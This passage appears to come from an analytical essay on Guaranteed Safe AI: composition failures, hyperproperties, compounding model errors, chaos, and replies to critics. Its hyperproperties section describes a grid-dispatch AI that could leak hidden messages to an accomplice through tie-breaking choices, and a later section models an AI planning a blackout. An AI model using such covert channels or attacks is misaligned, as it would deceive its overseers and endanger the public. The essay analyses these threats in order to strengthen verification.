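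The comparison with formal verification is imperfect because nobody had proved anything about the modules. The manager's instructions were like contracts that nobody had checked against the overall goal. The remedy restored a check on the complete system, which was possible because an agent can quickly run a sepsis classifier on 400 patient records. For a national grid, decomposition is supposed to avoid the need to check the whole system.

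The agents in that experiment at least had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people who share a resource, across 77 scenarios in four settings. It compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

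| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

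In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking, and one person had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In 94–99% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, somebody had sent the request to the agent that made the final commitment. But that agent often committed before reading its messages, so it had the request in view when it committed in only 47–67% of cases.

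These results measure group performance, and only indirectly safety. They partly support defenders of decomposition, since the right interface rule often fixed the failures. At the clinic, giving every agent three more instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings, 73% kept the request if the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference (47%), although a team lead had helped a great deal with the computing budget. Good interface rules existed in each setting, but they differed between settings, and the experimenters found them by studying what had gone wrong.

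A simpler experiment shows how a group can do badly even when every member responds sensibly to the evidence. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. The agents did not know these capacities and could not see one another's choices. All of them could learn that A, which had been out of action, had just completed a job. If all nine respond by choosing A, the group completes six jobs and B goes unused. If each agent instead chose A with a probability of 0.81, the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. A verifier could therefore prove that each agent acts on the evidence without showing that the group performs well, because the group's performance depends on how the agents' choices differ from one another, which is not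 a property of any single agent.

### Properties that a sound link can lose

The remaining claim in the critics' argument has mathematical support. Suppose a program handles a secret, either 0 or 1, and its specification permits it to output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. An observer who knows only the specification learns nothing from the output, since either secret could have produced it. A program that always outputs the secret meets this specification, but anyone who knows that it works this way can read the secret from its output.

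| Secret | Outputs that the specification permits | Output of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification permits everything the program does. The program is therefore a correct *refinement*, meaning a more detailed version that adds no new behaviour, and the specification is a sound over-approximation of it. Yet the program leaks the secret that the specification protects.

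This can happen because secrecy depends on more than one run. It requires another possible run with a different secret and the same output, and refinement may remove that run. A limit on voltage carries over because a verifier can check each run on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave properties like secrecy their name. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs belong to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all of its runs taken together. Examples include secure information flow and some terms in service agreements, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs.

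GS AI specifications may include hyperproperties. Suppose an AI that dispatches electricity can choose between two equally cheap power stations every five minutes. Each order meets the specification, but the AI could use its choices to send 288 bits a day to an accomplice who watches the grid. A proof that every order is safe would not rule this out.

One reply is to choose a stricter property that refinement preserves. The specification could demand that public outputs depend only on public inputs. A violation would then consist of two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. Clarkson and Schneider call properties of this type safety hyperproperties, and show that refinement preserves them. For the dispatcher, this might mean a fixed rule for breaking ties. However, the stricter property also forbids harmless variation, such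 as alternating between the stations at random to spread the wear, or encrypting a message with a random key so that it looks different every time. *Refinement-closed* properties, which are strict enough to survive every refinement, can also be too strict for systems made of several nondeterministic components. *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* (2009) weakens a class of them so that they can be applied to such systems.

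Another reply is to keep the property and change what counts as a refinement. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, accept a more detailed system only if it leaks nothing beyond what the specification already leaks. They also show that the logics of standard model-checking tools cannot in general express secrecy, so engineers would need different tools. McIver, in *The Secret Art of Computer Programming*, builds on a similar theory, which separates the refinements that preserve secrecy from those that don't. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* goes further and treats a specification as a condition on whole programs, so every hyperproperty that the first specification expresses or implies carries through to the finished program. Kestrel has tried this on simple examples. All of these methods require somebody to state the secrecy requirement at the start,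 including, in Alur and colleagues' framework, what the observer can see. An observer who can measure a computer's power consumption may learn things that its messages do not reveal.

A verifier can also check two copies of a system side by side, a technique called *self-composition*. "If both copies have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs" is an ordinary property of the pair. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) uses a temporal logic to extend this technique to a larger class of hyperproperties. But self-composition makes the state explosion worse, because a system with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

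Connecting two secure components can also destroy secrecy, as the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s. In a simplified version of his example, machines A and B send each other private messages at random times, and A also receives secret messages from outside. At some moment both machines stop, and each publicly displays whether its total number of private and secret messages, sent and received, is odd or even. Neither display alone reveals anything about the messages its machine received, because the machine also sent an unknown number. But A also counts every message that B counts, so the two totals differ by exactly the number of secret messages from outside. If one display reads "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that at least one secret message arrived.

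McCullough's remedy was again a stricter property, called restrictiveness, which does survive such connections. The formal results therefore leave decomposition possible for software, but engineers have to decide in advance which comparisons between runs matter, and they must either give up some acceptable designs or do harder proofs.

For an electricity grid, the most important comparison may be the one Ammann suggests, between the risk of a blackout with the AI and the risk if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a sound coarse model puts the yearly risk of a prolonged blackout between 0.2% and 1% in both cases. The AI could have raised the risk from 0.2% to 1%, even though the upper limits are equal. The verifier therefore also needs a lower limit on the risk without the AI, and even then it can prove only that the AI adds at most 0.8 percentage points. A fixed ceiling of 1% would avoid the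 comparison and would carry over from one level to the next. But it would permit an AI that made a very safe grid five times as dangerous, and on a grid where storms alone cause a 4% risk, it would reject an AI that cut the risk in half.

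## How do errors add up along a chain of approximate models?

A safety property that carries over from one level to the next still depends on approximate models for numbers such as the highest voltage a line will reach. To forecast an hour of grid frequency, a computer feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next one, so every error carries forward. Errors also pass to higher levels when a model of dispatch takes its inputs from a model of frequency. How large they become depends mostly on whether the system shrinks or magnifies earlier errors.

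### Errors over time

Suppose a model's prediction for the next step is off by at most ε, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. If eₜ is the error after t steps, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε.

A forecast that starts from the correct state is off by at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. Summing this series over T steps gives

error after T steps ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

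or simply εT when L is exactly 1. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.001.

| L | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 138 | about 10³⁹ |

After ten steps the three cases look similar, so a short test may not distinguish them. After 100 steps the third forecast is useless, and a better model would barely help, because halving ε halves the error but it returns to its old size about seven steps later.

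*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this bound for random systems, where the error is a distance between the predicted and the real probabilities. The proof compares both reality and the actual forecast with what the model would have predicted from the real state. That prediction differs from reality by the new mistake, which is at most ε, and from the forecast by the old error after one more step through the model, which is at most L times its previous size. One can instead pass the old error through the real system, so the bound holds with either the model's L or the real system's, whichever is smaller.

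The first row of the table shows *contraction*, which means that nearby trajectories of the system move closer together. With L = 0.9, an error shrinks to about half a percent of its original size after 50 steps. The total error cannot exceed ε/(1 − L), which is 0.01 here, however long the forecast. Automatic governors have roughly this effect on grid frequency. They pull it towards the same value whether it starts slightly high or slightly low, so an error in the starting estimate matters less over time.

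In other parts of the same grid, errors may not shrink over time. If a model overestimates the energy flowing into a battery by 0.1% of the battery's capacity every hour, and nothing corrects the error, its estimate of the stored energy is off by 10% of capacity after 100 hours. The second row covers this case, and the third covers chaotic systems such as the weather.

### Errors across levels

The same arithmetic applies to levels of description. Suppose a model has three levels, each adding an error of 0.01, and each level above the bottom multiplies the error it receives by 3. The bottom level's error triples twice, to 0.09. The middle level's error triples once, to 0.03, and the top level's stays at 0.01, for a total of 0.13.

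The bottom level contributes more than two thirds of this total error, although it is no less accurate than the others. Halving its error would cut the total to 0.085, whereas halving the top level's error would only cut it to 0.125. A team that improves the top level because the harm appears there may therefore gain very little.

Sometimes no finite multiplier bounds how much an error grows. If a protective relay disconnects a power station at 420 kilovolts, the station stays connected in a model that predicts 419.9 kilovolts but disconnects in one that predicts 420.1. A sound coarse model has to allow both outcomes whenever the predicted voltage is within its margin of error of the threshold. In a cascade like the one in Spain, the next station's voltage depends on whether the first station disconnects, so the range of possible outcomes widens quickly.

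Errors can also cancel out at coarser levels. Suppose a model forecasts the electricity demand of 10,000 households and is typically off by 0.5 kilowatts for each. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 50 kilowatts. If a heatwave makes every forecast 0.5 kilowatts too low, the total is off by 5,000 kilowatts. A worst-case proof has to use the larger figure. A probabilistic proof can use something near the smaller figure, but only if the modeller can justify the claim that the errors are independent in the real world.

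Contraction at the lower level also helps, because the fast process may settle before the slow level uses its result. This matters a lot when one coarse step covers many fine ones. If a model of the power electronics adds an error of one billionth every microsecond, the error passed up to dispatch after five minutes could reach 0.3 when L is 1, but would stay below one hundred-millionth when L is 0.9.

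A coarse level also takes fewer steps, so it has fewer chances to add new errors. The survey *World Models* (2026) attributes this advantage to hierarchical models. The benefit is limited in an unstable system. If each coarse step replaces ten fine steps with L = 1.1 and still adds only 0.001, the bound after the equivalent of 100 fine steps falls from 138 to about 9, which is still too large to be useful.

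### The chance that the model is simply wrong

So far the errors have been small deviations, which a verifier can cover with a margin. A model can also be wrong outright, for example by leaving out a fault that disconnects a line. The earlier formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, from Dalrymple and colleagues, covers this kind of error if ε is now the chance of being wrong at a given step. If ε is 0.001, a guarantee that holds for 1,000 steps within the model holds in reality with only 37% probability. Raising that probability to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that ε is that low, an engineer would need about 300,000 independent steps without an error.

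*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves essentially this formula. The proof tracks the overlap between the model's probabilities and the real ones, which agree completely at the start. If the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, at least 1 − ε of the remaining overlap survives that step, so at least (1 − ε)ⁿ is left after n steps. Older proofs added up the errors instead. With ε = 0.001, their bound on the misplaced probability reaches 100% after 1,000 steps and an impossible 200% after 2,000.

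The formula gives a lower bound, and the real figure may be much higher. A model can be wrong about a step without anyone being harmed. Its errors may also cluster in the same runs. If they all stem from one hidden fact that stays either true or false for the whole run, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error could be 99.9%.

But the floor holds only if the error rate at each step stays below ε given everything that has already happened in that run, not just on average over many runs. For example, 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps could each contain exactly one error, at a different step in every run. The error rate at each step would be 0.001 across the runs, as required, but no run would be free of errors.

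Lobel and Parr avoid this problem by assuming that the error limit holds in every state and for every policy. This is much stronger than assuming a low error rate on past data, and it is the assumption most likely to fail once an AI starts searching for good plans.

### Why search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose an AI compares 10,000 plans for running a grid, and its model is wrong about ten of them because it leaves out a fault. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of the ten. But leaving out the fault may also make those plans look cheap, because the model omits the expensive precautions they would need. If the ten look cheaper than all the others, an AI that picks the cheapest-looking plan will pick one of them. The verifier will not catch the error, because it relies on the same model.

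Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that, in a safety specification, a proxy for harm that works well in normal situations may fail once an AI optimises against it.

A new policy takes the system to states that the old data hardly cover, even when the model's errors don't happen to make that policy look better than it is. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *When to Trust Your Model* by training a model on data from one policy and testing it on others. The model's error rose as the policies moved further from the original, though it rose more slowly when the model had more data.

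*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. Its main theorem is that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks them all correctly or all equally. For any policy, one small change most improves the score in the model, and one most improves it in reality. If these two changes ever point in different directions, some small change raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

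The theorem includes reversals of any size, however trivial, so it is less serious than it sounds. The paper also gives a condition under which model and reality cannot disagree by more than a chosen amount, g. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model never misplaces more than a fraction d of the probability, this holds for any planning horizon shorter than √(g/d) steps. For g = 1 and d = 0.0001, that is 100 steps. Extending the horizon to 1,000 steps requires d to be one in a million, so a tenfold longer horizon requires a hundredfold smaller error. The result covers systems with finitely many states and actions.

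A sound over-approximation avoids this problem for safety, because it includes everything the real system could do in response to any action. The AI may still choose a plan that performs worse than the model predicts, but any plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. However, the modeller has to allow for the largest error in any state, including states nobody has ever visited, rather than the average error on the data.

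Without that protection, robots can learn from a model's errors. Researchers now train robots inside learned video models, which predict what a camera would see after each movement. In a tabletop curling task in *Rollback* (2026), a fixed model moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge partway through a prediction, although the real stone had stayed put. The predicted shot therefore got the wrong score, and the robot learned from it. *WoVR* (2026) describes how accumulated errors can lead a model to predict successes that would not really happen, which training then rewards.

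Training a robot inside a world model works better when doubtful predictions are given less weight. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports an average success rate of 63.7% with this method on three sets of simulated tasks, compared with 56.8% for an earlier way of training inside a world model and 48.7% for the robot's original policy. Even the earlier method, which relied more on doubtful predictions, improved on the original policy. An imperfect model can be very useful for finding better behaviour even when it is a poor basis for guarantees about that behaviour.

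Some learned models already predict well how often a robot policy will succeed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six existing policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, largely by correcting a tendency to show failed grasps as completed ones. But the six policies in the first study came from a public leaderboard, and nobody had optimised them against the model used to evaluate them. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model's predictions would hold for a policy that an AI selected because it scored well on that model.

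### How fast errors grow in practice

To limit growing errors, Janner and colleagues started many short predictions from real recorded states instead of a few long ones from the beginning. This became common in model-based reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act with the help of a learned model. It did not answer how errors grow when a long forecast is necessary.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested this in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, using simple three-variable systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems the error soon levelled off, as the bound for L below 1 predicts. In unstable ones it grew so fast that they could not plot it. Across their experiments, including simulated robots, the system's dynamics affected the error more than the type of neural network or how they trained it.

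Newer models are far more accurate, but the pattern persists. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of world model by giving them ten real steps of a simulation and having them predict the next 90. A model that learns equations of motion did best on a rotating object, with a mean squared error about 10,000 times smaller than the runner-up's. But as the forecasts got longer, this model's error grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less. On a task with a spinning object, errors eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest, leaving little to predict.

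Better design can slow the growth of error. Around the 30th prediction step, *SkyJEPA*, a 2026 model of a small drone, added about 0.06 per step to the error in the drone's estimated pose, compared with 0.14 for a baseline. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer imagined runs produced better robot policies, within the range it tested. Some compounding error was tolerable there because the aim was a better policy, which the developers could test afterwards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error as an open challenge, and adds that rare faults, often the ones that matter most for safety, may never appear in the training data.

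### Why the bounds are so loose, and what tightens them

Worst-case bounds are usually far larger than measured errors. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) compared one such bound with the actual gap between predicted and real rewards in 525 test systems. The bound held in every system, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 29 in one set of systems and 286 in the other.

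The worst-case bound can exceed the actual error, partly because errors rarely all have the same sign. When L, the most a step can multiply an earlier error, is 1, a hundred errors of 0.001 could add up to 0.1, but if their signs are random the total is typically about 0.01. L must also be large enough for the most sensitive state, even if the system seldom reaches it.

A third cause is that the usual formulas do not account for corrections. Suppose a deviation x grows by 10% per step, and a controller subtracts 0.3x each time. Together they multiply x by 0.8, so errors fade and the total stays below 0.005 when ε is 0.001. But Timor and colleagues' formula uses the sensitivities of the system and the controller separately, without their signs, so it does not account for the controller reducing the deviation. It combines them into a factor of 1.1 × (1 + 0.3) = 1.43, which would give a bound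 of about 8 trillion over 100 steps.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found an even wider gap between estimated and measured error growth in models of 50-node networks. Their estimated factors ranged from 8.7 to 225 per step. Even the smallest would multiply an error by about 10³⁰ over 32 steps, whereas the typical measured error hardly grew. A loose bound can also be a poor guide to which systems need attention. The most densely connected network had a factor of 225 but no divergent runs, while a network with a factor of 24 had divergent runs for all three random seeds.

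Engineers can tighten a bound by analysing the system and its controller together, which in the example above replaces 1.43 with 0.8. They can also calculate L separately for each region of states and prove that the system stays where L is small. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) uses a related idea in training by ending each imagined run when it leaves the region where the model seems accurate. A proof would need a region where the model's accuracy is certified rather than estimated.

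Another approach is to train the model to be less sensitive. Song and Cai did this by penalising both large network weights and errors on long forecasts, which prevented the divergence they had seen. Timor and colleagues show that lower sensitivity tightens their bound, but warn that it may also make the model less accurate at each step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces exponential growth with a linear bound by limiting how far each prediction can move from the last. This keeps forecasts from reaching absurd values, but a forecast within sensible limits can still be wrong.

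Tighter error bounds help only to a limited extent. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point, about 1,000 steps matter, and the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step. The traditional bound allows the predicted score to be off by nearly 10,000 points, ten times the maximum score. Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of about 909 points, which is below the maximum score but still too large to be useful. They also prove that no one can tighten the bound without further information, because the error in one simple system equals it exactly. At every step, that system has a small chance of entering a bad state it never leaves, and the model omits this chance. To get a better guarantee, an engineer has to prove a property of the particular system that rules this out, such as that it always recovers from bad states.

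## Does chaos rule out long-range guarantees?

Some systems magnify errors however good the model is. A system is *chaotic* if its state stays within limits while tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. Mathematicians call this growth *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* and measure its speed with the *Lyapunov exponent*, λ. If two states start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is typically about

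δ₀ · e^(λt),

until it is as large as the system allows. A positive λ means that small errors grow, and a negative λ means that they fade.

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. Making the measurements ten times as accurate keeps the forecast useful for only about 6.6 more days (2 × log₂ 10), and the next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6. Extending the forecast by a month requires measurements about 33,000 times as accurate, and extending it by a year requires them to be about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate.

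This is discouraging, but it isn't an absolute limit if better measurements can always extend the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some flows can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however good the measurements are.

### Why finer measurements buy less and less time

Lorenz's more famous equations, from 1963, have three variables and describe motion of one characteristic size. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that they do not describe how flows at different scales interact, which was the subject of the 1969 paper. Air swirls in eddies of every size, and small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon ruins the forecast for those eddies, then for eddies twice as large, and so on.

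In a common kind of turbulence, the speed of the air in an eddy is proportional to the cube root of the eddy's size. The time an eddy takes to turn over is therefore proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddies they measure, they gain 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, times as much as from the previous halving. If the first halving gains one hour, the next gains 38 minutes and the one after that 24 minutes. Even infinitely many halvings gain only

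1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … = 1/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 hours.

The result depends on how speed changes with size. If speed were proportional to size, all eddies would take equally long to turn over, every halving would add the same amount of forecast time, and there would be no limit. The atmosphere shows both patterns. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the change at about 400 kilometres, with diminishing returns below that size. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that it mixed the two patterns. Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the pattern with diminishing returns.

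In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) tested how small an initial disturbance can be and still make turbulence unpredictable. They simulated a simplified model of turbulence with values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, and added only the random motion of molecules. Within seconds to minutes, this noise made eddies of every size from about 10 centimetres upwards unpredictable. *Spontaneous stochasticity* means that the large-scale flow stays random even as the noise and the viscosity both shrink towards zero.

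In their simulations, an eddy of size ℓ becomes random after a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3), which is about 10 seconds for one metre and 17 minutes for one kilometre. The table applies this rule to a forecaster predicting eddies one kilometre across.

| Smallest eddies measured accurately | Time gained by the last halving | Total forecast time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 6.1 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
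| 250 m | 3.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| 125 m | 2.4 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| 62.5 m | 1.5 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| All sizes | | 16.6 minutes |

Bandak and colleagues used a simplified model because no computer can simulate the full Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow under such conditions. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) calls it an open question whether those equations have a finite forecast limit, but finds evidence for such a limit in atmospheric simulations and operational forecasts. It adds that the effect is intermittent, and that forecasters can often predict when it will occur by running many forecasts from slightly different starting states.

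Some meteorologists doubt that a butterfly in Brazil can cause a tornado in Texas. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today, argues that it cannot, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. However, the simulations by Bandak and colleagues include this friction, and the disturbances in them come from thermal noise, which is everywhere. Durran and Gingrich (2014) argue that today's regional forecasts may often fail because of errors in the large-scale weather, long before errors from the smallest scales reach them.

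### What AI weather models show about the limit

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now rival the best physics-based models at forecasts of up to ten days or so. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested one of these networks, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, by starting several forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, the differences grew enormously within hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too small. Taken at face value, the Pangu-Weather result would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

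In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models. The physics-based model reached a limit at about 12 to 13 days, by their definition of a useless forecast. Some AI models again showed no limit. Others showed signs of one, at 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but it came from numerical noise. For two models, the noise disappeared when they used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. All these experiments started from a single date.

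Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four AI models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales, but the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. This evidence is limited because the forecasts covered only five days from one date. Also, at a scale of 400 kilometres, the forecasts from three of the models already differed at the start by about as much as they could, so fast growth was not possible.

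Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that training data that omit small, fast motions explain both why a model can forecast so well and why it lacks the butterfly effect. They trained networks on a standard test system with slow and fast variables. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller than the real system's. It also predicted the slow variables much better than a network trained on everything. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour time steps but for only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps, and small errors grew faster with the shorter steps. Part of this drop may occur simply because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can make a new error at each one.

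A coarse model can predict the most likely course of events well and still understate how far reality may depart from it. If a verifier treated that model's range of forecasts as the full range of possibilities, it would rule out events that can happen, and its safety proof would not cover them.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that weather may be predictable much more than two weeks ahead. They used Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and adjusted each forecast's starting state until the forecast best matched the weather that followed. Forecasts for 61 dates in 2020 stayed useful for 27.5 days on average, compared with 9.3 days for Pangu-Weather by the same standard. The resemblance to the real weather remained statistically significant until day 33. Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may affect large-scale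 weather only weakly.

Vonich and Hakim's result calls for caution because they knew the outcome when they chose the starting states, and nobody has a method for finding such states in advance. Much of their adjustment also probably corrected GraphCast's own faults, since the adjusted states cut the error on day four by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. And for more than 14 days, they had to store the numbers with about 16 digits instead of 7, though no instrument measures the atmosphere that precisely. With so much freedom, a search could find a starting state that makes the model follow the observed path without being closer to the true state of the air. Even if the limit is 33 days, nobody can forecast the weather on a particular evening next winter.

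### Bounding a system without predicting it

A safety proof doesn't always need a forecast. Lorenz's equations of 1963 show the difference:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

Their Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so an error of one millionth grows to about 10, a large part of the system's whole range, in roughly 18 units of time. After that, a forecast is worthless. But a few lines of algebra put a permanent limit on where the system can go. Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Then

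V′ = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)(z − 19)² + 5,776/3,

which is negative everywhere on the surface of a ball of radius 40 around that point. A trajectory that starts inside the ball can therefore never leave it. The proof doesn't require knowing where in the ball the system starts.

The limit is loose, however. The ball allows z to reach 78, but z stays below about 50 once simulations have settled down. If a specification required z to stay below 60, this proof could not show that the system meets it.

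In 1999 the mathematician Warwick Tucker proved a much sharper result, that the Lorenz attractor exists. This is the thin, butterfly-shaped set that computer pictures had long suggested trajectories settle onto. Tucker covered part of the plane z = 27 with small rectangles and had a computer follow each one until it crossed the plane again. The program kept an upper and a lower limit for every number, so rounding errors could not invalidate the result. Every rectangle landed back inside the starting region. Trajectories from that region therefore keep returning to it forever, apart from exceptional ones that run into the point (0, 0, 0). Trajectories can slow down without limit near that point, so Tucker treated it separately with algebra. He also proved that nearby trajectories move apart, so the system is chaotic even though its trajectories stay confined.

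Tucker followed each rectangle for only one circuit, and following a region for a long time is much harder. The *reachable set* is the set of all states that a system could be in at a given time, and a verifier usually encloses it in simple shapes such as boxes. Suppose a system only rotates its states by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier draws a new upright box around the result each time. An upright box around a rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Verification researchers call this the *wrapping effect* and reduce it with tilted boxes or curved shapes.

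Better shapes can't remove the stretching that chaos itself causes. The verifier can divide the starting region into smaller boxes, but keeping them small while their width doubles ten times multiplies the number of boxes needed by about 1,000 for each direction in which the system stretches, or about a billion for three directions. Proving that every path starting in a region returns to it avoids this growth, because a short calculation then gives a guarantee for all time. Someone still has to find a suitable region, which is harder for a global weather model with millions of variables than for Lorenz's equations, which have three.

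### Does a proof need to know the starting state?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of GS AI, argues that proving anything about the real world would require detailed and complete data about its present state, as well as a correct model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only a model that makes exact predictions needs such data, and that a model that allows for uncertainty can start from a range of states. Lorenz's equations support this reply, since any state that starts inside the ball stays there. But the approach only works where somebody can prove a tight enough limit. The essay accepts that GS AI is best suited to domains that are well understood and "not dominated by chaotic dynamics".

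Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the broader objection that chaos makes the world too complex to model. One is that the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but may make it expensive. Suppose a forecast gives tomorrow evening's electricity demand to within 1 gigawatt, while demand on an evening next winter could fall anywhere in a range of 10 gigawatts. Proving that supply will meet demand tomorrow requires enough spare capacity to cover the 1 gigawatt, while proving it today for next winter requires enough to cover all 10. The range must also include unprecedented weather extremes, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of AI weather models.

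A grid operator could avoid much of this difficulty by proving safety one day at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest letting an AI run for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This works if the system can always reach a safe state by the end of the period. But it can miss slow harms. An AI that drains a reservoir in spring may pass every daily check and still cause a shortage in August, unless the specification sets a minimum water level for each date.

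### Does an attacker need as good a model as a defender?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, second, that a dangerous AI's ability to plan would show that accurate enough world models are possible. Chaos does restrict attackers too, since no AI can rely on a plan that needs a storm over a particular city in three months' time. But an attacker can choose plans that don't need long-range forecasts. For example, it can prepare to disable a power line and then wait for a cold evening, which it can detect by measuring the temperature at the time.

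Suppose there are 200 ways to cause a blackout and the attacker understands only five, each with an independent 50% chance of working. If it can try all five, it has a 97% chance of success. A defender who examines the 200 ways separately, with an independent 99% chance of being right about each, has only a 13% chance of being right about all of them. The attacker can therefore succeed with a much worse model than this defender needs. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry when they criticise safety testing, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The asymmetry is an equally strong objection to their inference from capable AI to adequate world models.

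But the defender doesn't have to examine every attack separately. The ball around Lorenz's system rules out infinitely many trajectories at once, without predicting any of them. Similarly, if a physical switch keeps the AI from controlling more than 2% of a grid's generation, and engineers can show that the grid survives any sudden change of that size, they have excluded every attack that works through those generators. They need much less detail than an attacker would, but their assumptions have to hold in every case. If the AI could also influence demand by changing the prices that customers see, the limit on generation would not rule out attacks through demand.

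This reply also covers only harm that an AI plans. An AI with no harmful aim can still cause harm by scheduling too little reserve just before a storm that nobody could have predicted.

They are right in their remaining reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. But they add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either. That doesn't follow, because different methods need different assumptions. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for over a century without an agreed account of how they work, relying on records of what had happened to earlier patients. That method assumes future patients will resemble past ones, but doesn't need a model of the brain.

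Such records are less useful for a new and powerful AI, which may change the conditions the records came from. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, so that a million safe miles no longer show what the next million will be like. Testing and proof may then both fail, for different reasons, and a weakness in one is not evidence that the other's assumptions are true.

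## Can living things and human behaviour be modelled without emptying the guarantee?

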